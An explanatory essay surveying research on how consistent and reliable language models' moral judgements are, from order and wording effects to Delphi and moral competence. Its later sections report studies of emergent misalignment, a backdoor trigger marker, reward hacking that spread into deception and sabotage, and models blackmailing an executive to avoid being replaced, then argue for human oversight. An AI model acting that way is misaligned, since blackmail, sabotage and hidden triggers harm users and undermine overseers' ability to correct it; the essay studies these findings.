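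A model might judge better if it explains its reasoning first, so a verdict that changes when it does could be a correction. The position of the instructions is morally irrelevant, so verdicts that change with it are the clearest sign in this study of a fault in the models. The figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the researchers chose equal numbers of posts from four types of verdict, which made ambiguous posts more common in the sample than on the forum.

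Verdicts changed most when the models received only the story, without a list of verdicts. In that case, 55% of verdicts differed from those the models chose from the list. Part of this difference is due to measurement, since another model had to sort the free replies into the five categories, and even two human coders agreed on only 66% of a sample. The coders agreed on 89% when they had to decide only whether the reply blamed the narrator. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases with the list and in 9.2% without it. Without the list, they often offered sympathy and practical advice instead. People who consult a chatbot usually just describe their problem, so it will probably tell them they are at fault much less often than it would in a multiple-choice test.

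*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that relabelling the options in a dilemma can change a model's verdict. The study used dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one group or another. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed 53% of the valid answers of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and 20% of those of Llama 3.1 70B, a larger one from 2024. Across 16 versions of the prompt, with different labels, orders and punctuation, Llama 3.1 gave the same answer to only 12.6% of the dilemmas.

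Both models are now old, but the study also exposed a mistake that can affect tests of any model. An earlier researcher had concluded that Llama 2 preferred to save the larger group, but in his dataset the option that saved more people came first in about three quarters of the relevant cases. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favour saving more people. When Oh and Demberg balanced the order, several of the preferences he had reported for various models disappeared or changed.

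Instability in these dilemmas is not always a moral fault. Oh and Demberg counted how often Llama 3.1 gave inconsistent answers to three versions of a prompt. When the groups differed only in gender, its answers were inconsistent in 70% of cases on average, close to the 75% expected from random guessing. Someone who thought gender irrelevant but had to pick a group would also choose arbitrarily. When the choice was between people and pets, where most of us would see a reason to choose one side, its answers were inconsistent in only 16% of cases.

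### Whether GPT-4o would pull the lever

In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, approved of pulling the lever in the trolley problem much more often than GPT-4o, which answers without that reasoning. They took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test on GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, adding different versions of the question.

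The original prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no, without describing the case. One new version described the case in full, and another used the question "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers in 100 runs of each version. The models date from July 2024 to April 2025.

| Model | Lever: original | Lever: described | Lever: permissible? | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
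|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o scored low on the original question mainly because it gave no clear answer in 69% of runs. It answered "no" in only 17%, so a moral objection to pulling the lever does not explain the low score. Himmelreich blames the words "Should I", which he thinks make the model treat the question as a request for advice and respond cautiously. But the full description also produced 100% "yes" answers, apparently with those words still in the prompt. "Should I" therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it may cause trouble when the model receives no details of the case.

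Himmelreich treats the versions as equivalent, but an act can be permissible without being what someone ought to do. GPT-4o-mini could therefore answer, without contradiction, that pushing the man off the footbridge is permissible and that the user should not push him. Its answers probably did not reflect this distinction, however. On the lever case it answered "yes" to every version, including one that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its apparent stability there shows only a tendency to answer "yes".

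People's verdicts tend to be steadier about the footbridge case than about the lever case. GPT-4o showed the same pattern in this test, but o3-mini's verdicts were steadier about the lever case. Researchers therefore cannot use findings about people or another model to predict which of a model's verdicts will be unsteady.

GPT-4o's answers also changed over time. On 5 March 2026, its answer to the original question was "yes" in 30% of runs. Nine days later the figure was 14%, although OpenAI's system reported the same model version on both dates. Himmelreich suspects OpenAI had changed the safety filters around the model, but could not confirm this. An error rate measured one month may therefore be wrong the next, even for users who have not switched models.

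The rate of inconsistency also varies between prompts. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) kept the content of its scenarios constant and tested whether models reasoned consistently within one school of ethics. The models contradicted themselves at rates from near zero to 78%, depending on the test.

### Newer models in conversation

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested four more recent models in conversations of two to five turns. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The others were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-pro. A simulated user described one of 200 dilemmas, gave one reason for acting and one against, and asked what to do. The researchers varied these conversations to produce 48,000 in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated each reply on a nine-point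 scale from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

Reversing the order of the two reasons switched the advice between recommending the act and advising against it in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. All four models gave more weight to whichever reason came last, mainly when the reasons came in separate messages. When both were in one message, the order made little difference on average. Presenting the reasons separately instead of together also reversed the advice in 10% to 24% of cases.

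These rates probably include some random variation. Tennant and colleagues turned the models' randomness setting to zero, but they note that commercial models can still give different answers to the same question, and they could not afford to repeat the runs. Random changes would not consistently favour the later reason, so the order effect is real. It is less clear whether the effect is always a mistake. A user who raises an objection only after hearing the model's first reply may be signalling that the objection still troubles her. The order in the experiment was arbitrary, but a model could have learned to respond to such signals from ordinary conversations.

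The models' average ratings did not change when the simulated user added irrelevant remarks about the weather, while a relevant new consideration moved them by up to 0.66 points. That is encouraging, though individual ratings may have shifted in opposite directions and left the average unchanged.

When the user began by saying what she thought she should do, the verdicts of GPT-5.4-pro and the Gemini models moved towards her view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, at most about half a step on the scale. Single cases moved by as much as 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. A model that resists one kind of irrelevant influence may not resist another. The small model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained to ignore the order of options accepted the user's framing slightly more often after training (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%).

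Many current models can reason at length before they answer, which might make their verdicts steadier. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* compared answers with reasoning on and off, or nearly off, in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 1 of 100 scenarios for Claude and for Gemini, 6 for GPT-5.5, 8 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen. Some of this may be chance, because verdicts also varied between identical runs in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Claude produced an average of 33 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per question, compared with 2,639 for Qwen, so the test is weak evidence of what Claude would do if it reasoned for longer.

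In a small test of rewording, the same study had each model judge ten pairs of scenarios that made the same point in different words. The models gave matching verdicts on nine or all ten pairs, with or without reasoning. This is much better than the rates in older studies, but ten pairs are too few to establish a low error rate. Even a perfect score on ten random pairs could not rule out a reversal rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level. The scenarios are also not a random sample of what users ask, because the author wrote them.

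Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that reasoning did little to make older models' verdicts more stable. When they changed the instructions given to four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, 19.4% of verdicts changed, only slightly fewer than for models that did not reason at length. The reasoning models reconsidered more often in cases where their verdicts were unstable, probably because those cases were harder.

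### Ranking one wrong against another

A judge can also be inconsistent across several cases even if each verdict looks reasonable. Suppose she thinks that breaking a promise is worse than insulting a priest, that insulting a priest is worse than disobeying a parent, and that disobeying a parent is worse than breaking a promise. These verdicts form a circle, so no ranking of the three acts fits them all. A set of comparisons without such circles is transitive.

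*Do large language models rank moral values?* tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick for transitivity between January and April 2026, with extended reasoning switched off. The models chose the worse of two wrongs in all 21 possible pairings of seven kinds, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. The researchers used six sets of examples, from severe to mild, and presented each set in both orders, making 12 tests per model and 60 in total. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer instead of repeating each question.

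In 36 of the 60 tests (60%), the answers that a model rated as more likely formed a consistent ranking of the seven items. GPT-5.2 produced a consistent ranking in 10 of its 12 tests. A model that chose at random would produce one only about once in 400 tests, because the 21 two-way choices can come out in about 2.1 million ways and only 5,040 of those form a consistent ranking.

The researchers also applied a stricter standard that required the model to assign at least 90% probability to the favoured answer in every pair. Only eight tests met it, and six of those were of GPT-5.2. Failing this standard is not necessarily a fault, because a sensible judge might think two wrongs are about equally bad.

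The effect of order is harder to justify. Reversing which wrong came first in each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of circles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. A single reversed pair out of 21 is enough to count as a change, so even an independent 9% chance of reversal for each pair would produce some change in about 86% of comparisons. Some changes were much larger than a single reversal. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other.

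When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 tests, four of the five models produced a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average matched none of the rankings from the individual tests. The researchers call this an illusion created by averaging. The criticism is fair where the average mixes different examples, since a severe betrayal may be worse than a slight injury. But averaging over the two orders in which the options are presented can also remove a preference for whichever comes first, revealing a ranking it had hidden.

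### The same questions put to people

Models' verdicts seem to change about as often as people's do in some studies. Three identical runs disagreed on 4% to 13% of the Reddit posts, and people reversed 14% of their verdicts on identical dilemmas after a week. But the cases, the possible answers and the time between verdicts all differed, so these figures cannot show whether models or people are more consistent. A fair comparison would require both to answer the same questions.

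In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media. Their first study compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction over action more strongly than the people did.

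In the second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues replicated this result. They also varied the question so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" either way, but people did not. In an example from 404 Media, someone is on an important call when their roommate needs help. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. Elkins and Chun later found small models that also rejected both a proposal and its opposite.

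The preference for "no" is the more serious fault, because models give conflicting answers to the same dilemma depending on how the question is worded. That is an error whichever answer is right. The preference for inaction shows a difference between models and people, but it is not clearly a mistake, since many people and some moral theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. If that view is right, the models may sometimes have judged better than the people.

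Comparisons between models and people can be unfair even when both are asked the same questions. For *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas with the same wording and rating scale that earlier studies had used with people. The models sometimes refused to answer, on the grounds that they had no moral preferences, and the researchers then told them to choose an option. Answers given under that instruction may differ from the advice the models would give a user.

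Cheung and colleagues showed that several widely used models in 2025 had a bias towards answering "no" that people did not share. Their comparison does not show that models are more easily swayed than people in general, and it predates the newer models in the conversation and transitivity tests. Those later studies did not test a group of people on the same reworded or reordered cases.

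## What a model's errors show about its ethics as a whole

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, put a system called Delphi online. Visitors typed in an act or a situation, and Delphi returned a short verdict such as "It's wrong" or "It's okay". People soon shared its worst answers on social media. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Delphi labelled drunk driving wrong but "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one" acceptable. Visitors could get a favourable verdict on any immoral act, even genocide, by adding "if it makes everyone happy". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labelled spending $15 billion on one's children's Christmas presents wasteful but spending $15 million okay. Within days the website carried a disclaimer.

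### What each side inferred from Delphi

Delphi's makers had evidence in its favour. They had trained the language model on 1.7 million judgements by crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi agreed with crowd workers on 92.8% of unseen test examples. GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without worked examples in their prompts.

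The two sides had looked at different samples. Visitors were searching for absurd answers, so their examples could not show how often Delphi went wrong. The researchers took their test examples from the same collection as the training examples, so the 92.8% score could not show how well Delphi would do on the questions visitors invented. The score also measures agreement with the crowd workers, who were mostly white, educated Americans and may have been wrong themselves.

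Still, the genocide answer is stronger evidence against Delphi than most of its blunders, because the case is obvious and the phrase that produced the error also produced errors about other acts. Visitors had therefore found a shared cause of error. That was a good reason to distrust Delphi whenever a question included an excuse, but a much weaker reason to distrust its verdict that helping a friend is good. Delphi could also take account of context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 test situations of this kind, and whenever they added context to a simple act, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction as people's.

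Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi systematically for prejudice. They combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, including about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class and none of those about groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. Some of these rejections may not have been moral errors, because "have the right" can be read as describing the world as it is. When the researchers wrote "should have the right" instead, Delphi rejected only 0.2%.

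Jiang and colleagues then retrained Delphi with crowd workers' judgements on about 78,000 queries from visitors, and the failure rate on the original wording fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The visitors' queries therefore helped to find and reduce Delphi's faults. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues concluded that Delphi was not ready to guide people's everyday decisions. They recommended combining what a model learns from people's judgements with explicit moral principles.

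In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) called any system of this kind "unsafe at any accuracy", so their objection does not depend on the blunders. Delphi's makers said it only described what people think, but Talat and colleagues replied that a system which answers "It's wrong" is telling its user what to do, and giving the average opinion the authority of a correct answer. Averaging a crowd's guesses works well for the weight of an ox, because the ox can be weighed, but averaging moral opinions works badly in places where most people are prejudiced against Roma. Talat and colleagues added that societies improve their ethics through debate, and that a machine can neither take part in a debate nor answer for its verdicts.

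The point about averages shows why 92.8% agreement is not 92.8% accuracy. But the point about accountability does not show that Delphi's verdicts are unreliable, because a judge whom nobody can hold accountable may still be right nearly all the time. Lack of accountability is a reason not to let a system make decisions, and it applies equally to a system that never makes a mistake.

### From verdicts to moral competence

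Delphi's critics and its makers both judged it mainly by its verdicts. Moral competence also involves noticing what matters morally in a case, weighing it and acting on it. Someone who copied every answer from a wise friend would give good verdicts without being able to do this.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethics of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. In 33 papers, the researchers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the models had actually reached their verdicts for the reasons they gave. Only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

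Snoswell and colleagues doubt that most moral questions have a single reference answer, since reasonable people disagree about them. They propose that a model should give verdicts within an acceptable range, justify them adequately, treat similar cases alike and make only reasonable mistakes. If an adviser's mistakes are reasonable, such as giving a little too much weight to loyalty, other people can predict them and take precautions. Delphi approved of genocide when a question included a few cheerful words, an error nobody could have predicted from its other answers.

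The survey also criticises the cases that researchers use, nearly all of which are short stories with the irrelevant details already removed. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether this makes models look better than they are. They asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 to name the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs, without a reference answer.

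The first experiment used 12 published stories. The second used 12 new ones, with less morally loaded language and the relevant features buried among irrelevant details. About as many people assessed the answers in the second experiment as in the first. The table shows how many of the six models did significantly better or worse than the members of the public.

| Task | Published stories | New stories |
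|---|---|---|
| Noticing what matters | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighting it | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons | 1 better | No difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | 1 better | No difference |
| Spotting missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

The differences behind the reversal in the first row are modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst at noticing what matters in the new stories. Its score implies that assessors would prefer its answer to a member of the public's about 41% of the time, when 50% would mean that the two were equally good. The human answers were also stronger than usual, because the researchers chose the best of several for each story but did not do this for the models. The assessors may also have been reacting partly to style.

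The results for Claude still show how comparing only conclusions can miss a fault. Claude was worse than people at noticing and weighting the relevant features of the new stories, but not significantly worse at reaching a conclusion.

MoReBench, a test that Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, examines models' reasoning in more detail, using 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 scoring criteria written by experts. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models met 77.5% of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those for logical reasoning. MINT Lab infers that models have learned to produce inoffensive answers without the reasoning that would support them. The figures fit that explanation but do not establish it, because a model can presumably meet many of the criteria for avoiding harm by leaving something out, but it gets credit for a logical step only if it writes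 the step down. The test also cannot show whether the model used the reasoning it wrote.

### Good verdicts for bad reasons

Suppose a mother asks a model whether she may secretly read her teenage son's diary, and it advises her not to. This is good advice if the boy has a right to privacy and is in no danger. But suppose the model gave it only because it tends to advise against anything described as done "secretly". Then it will tell her she may read the diary if she leaves the word out, and it will advise her against secretly planning a surprise party. Its good advice about the diary is therefore no evidence that it would respect people's privacy in other cases.

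A second model, by contrast, gives proper weight to the son's privacy and safety. But when the mother mentions that he has been taking some tablets, the model wrongly treats them as harmless and advises her to leave the diary alone when she ought to intervene. Its advice is wrong because of a medical error, which gives her more reason to distrust it about drugs than about privacy.

A single verdict is not enough to distinguish these models, so an examiner has to change one feature of the case at a time, for instance by removing the word "secretly" while leaving the boy's privacy at stake. Asking the model for its reasons is quicker but less dependable. MINT Lab describes a 2025 study by Samway and colleagues that used 640 versions of the trolley problem. Models' reasoning before a verdict appealed more to duties, while their explanations afterwards appealed more to consequences. Those explanations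 may therefore be a poor guide to how the models reached their verdicts.

### Steadier verdicts without better judgement

Training a model with unstable verdicts to be more consistent may not improve its judgement, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues show why. They took 156 dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels and had a small model write eight competing arguments about each, from the standpoint of a given ethical theory. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it preferred. If its preference depended on which argument came first, the pair counted as a tie.

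After the training, reversing the options changed the model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas less than half as often. The model also became blunter, using "must" and "should" more often, and the share of evasive replies to people seeking advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But it still tended to side with whoever was telling the story. When the researchers presented a quarrel once from each side, it supported both narrators in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It also became slightly more likely to accept a questionable assumption in the user's message.

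De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to start from the nearest premise, which is usually the user's. Another of their results fits this explanation. Instead of training the model, they put four worked examples in its prompt. Reversing the options then changed only 2.1% of its verdicts, and it took both sides in only 26.8% of quarrels, but it accepted the user's assumptions in 29.0% of posts, up from about 5%.

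Greater consistency in one task did not even carry over to a similar one. When the trained model had to judge which of two arguments by other people was better, the order of the arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. These results come from one small model, which the researchers trained only once in each way, and larger models may behave differently. But they show that a model's faults can be fairly independent. Discovering that the order of the options sways a model reveals little about whether it flatters its users, and correcting the first fault gives little reason to expect the second to disappear.

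If a model gives the same verdict in either order without being trained to, that is some evidence of careful judgement, because careful judges do this more often than careless ones. Once developers train models to pass the test, careless models will pass too, so a good result shows little more than that the training worked.

### When a narrow fault spreads

Other faults do spread. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, in which they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user about them. None of the examples included anything about ethics.

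The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice to a bored user, or chose leading Nazis as dinner guests. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. The model still answered most questions acceptably, but a fault in how it wrote code had affected its answers about power, violence and human worth.

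For comparison, the researchers trained another model on secure code. It gave almost no such answers, so training on code was not enough to cause the change. They trained a further model on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a computer security class. This model also gave almost no such answers. The assistant in these examples was helping its users rather than deceiving them, as it had in the original examples.

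The two models had learned to write the same flawed programs, but only one had become untrustworthy on other subjects. An auditor who saw only the programs could not have told the models apart. Ordinary models also write insecure code by mistake, so one flawed program is weak evidence of anything worse. Evidence that a model is deliberately hiding the flaws from its users would be much more serious, because a model that deceives people about code may also harm them in other ways.

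Later research supports the idea that the common factor is something like a character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI found that models changed in this way contained patterns of activity associated with morally dubious characters in their training text. A model gave harmful answers more often when the team strengthened one of these patterns and less often when they weakened it. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a model's normal answers. Other researchers produced the same change in models with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, so it does not depend on code.

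In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported a related effect in a model trained without any examples of malicious behaviour. The model learned to cheat on programming tests during training, then began to deceive people and sabotage work in other settings. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in these tests, it still cheated but showed much less of the other misconduct. As with the security class, the wider effect depended on whether the context made the behaviour acceptable.

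A shared cause can also remain hidden. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain marker. About half its answers to the selected questions were harmful when the marker was present, compared with less than 0.1% when it was absent. An auditor who did not know about the marker could have asked hundreds of questions, found nothing wrong, and learned nothing about how the model answered when the marker was present.

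These experiments show that a fault in a model can affect subjects that seem unrelated to it, so it is not safe to assume that an error is confined to the subject where it appeared. They do not show how often ordinary training produces such faults, because Betley and colleagues caused theirs on purpose, with thousands of examples.

### The same fault in every copy

A fault in a language model recurs wherever that model is used. Anthropic makes this point in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the values and conduct the company wants its models to have. All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training, so their choices are closely correlated and their mistakes add up. An unsound ethics adviser at a hospital has a more limited effect, because the hospital can ask somebody else and most other hospitals will have different advisers.

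A fault that affects one verdict in a thousand might never be noticed in a human adviser who gives 500 verdicts in her career, but a model that gives ten million verdicts a day would make the same mistake 10,000 times a day. Asking several copies of the model does not help much, because they will all share any systematic error.

Models from different companies are more useful as a check. In a 2025 study of over 10,000 quarrels from Reddit, Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that seven models often disagreed, but their combined judgements came close to the consensus of the forum's users. This suggests that some of the models' errors were independent, although the companies train them on much the same text and the forum's users are not always right.

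Copying also has an advantage. What researchers discover about one copy of a model applies to every copy under the same conditions, whereas testing one doctor reveals little about another's prejudices. If the developer corrects a fault, every user can benefit.

### What models say and what they do

A model might give good verdicts when asked about ethics and still behave badly when carrying out a task. Snoswell and colleagues say that models understand morality much better than they behave, but their survey does not measure the gap.

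In *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (2025), Xu and colleagues compared models' opinions with their choices, using matching questions about what a model thinks and what it would do. For example, one question might ask whether people should return lost property, and its match might describe finding a wallet and ask the model to choose between keeping it and handing it in. Several models often gave inconsistent answers, on ethics and other subjects. When the researchers trained models to improve only their opinions or only their choices, the effects on the other were weak and unpredictable. This suggests that opinions and choices don't come from a single faculty, because correcting one should then have corrected the other.

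But the "deeds" in this study are also answers to questions, since the model only had to say what it would do. *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, tested something closer to real conduct. They gave 16 models control of an email account at an imaginary company. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Several models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going ahead, so they would have passed a test that only asked for their verdict on blackmail.

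The scenario was contrived and gave the models few other ways to avoid replacement. They may also have treated it as fiction. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail much more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real than when it wrote that the situation was probably a test. The models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to their successors. The experiment shows that a model can condemn an act and do it anyway, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

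People also state moral views that they don't act on. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust reported in 2014 that professors of ethics were more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but no less likely, as far as the survey could show, to have eaten it at their last evening meal. We don't usually conclude that such a professor's moral judgement is unreliable. She may be right about meat but too weak-willed to give it up. A user who wants only a model's opinion can judge the model in a similar way, but a company that gives a model access to its email cannot, because the model's conduct then matters more than its opinions.

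### Possible flaws as a reason for oversight

A model's good verdicts may rest on bad reasons, its faults may appear only in untested conditions, and its conduct may not match its opinions. Anthropic's constitution treats this kind of uncertainty as a reason for human oversight. It says that training is still far from perfect, so any version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to notice and correct such flaws before they do much damage. Claude should therefore not undermine legitimate human oversight, for example by deceiving the people responsible for it or resisting being shut down, even if it believes that doing so would be right. It may still object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong.

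This argument can apply to Claude even if its values are probably good, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Imagine a million models, 99% of which have good values, and suppose each faces one situation in which it might resist correction. A model with good values decides to resist in one case in 10,000, and a model with bad values in one case in 100. Then 99 good models and 100 bad ones will decide to resist, so only about half of the models that resist have good values, compared with 99% of all the models. A model that decides to resist should therefore take its decision as a sign that something may be wrong with its judgement, however convincing its reasons seem.

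The overseers may have bad values too. A company might retrain a model because it refused to help with something profitable and harmful, or a government might take control of the company. If the model's judgement was better than theirs, oversight would replace good values with worse ones. The constitution acknowledges that its approach may lead to worse outcomes in cases where resistance would have been right, and accepts this because nobody can yet verify which models deserve that much trust. This is reasonable for now, but only if there is some check on the overseers. A model that is allowed to refuse to help provides one, though it is weak if the overseers can train the refusal away. Courts, outside auditors and rival companies are more dependable because the developer does not control them.

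The experiments on emergent misalignment also suggest that a fault that spread through Claude's values could weaken its willingness to accept oversight, which comes from the same training. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by asking Claude to treat its commitment to oversight as a priority that does not depend on its other moral reasoning. But Claude still has to learn this commitment, and the people who rely on it would have to judge from Claude's behaviour whether it had. They therefore also need safeguards that work without Claude's cooperation, such as limits on what it can access and records it cannot alter.
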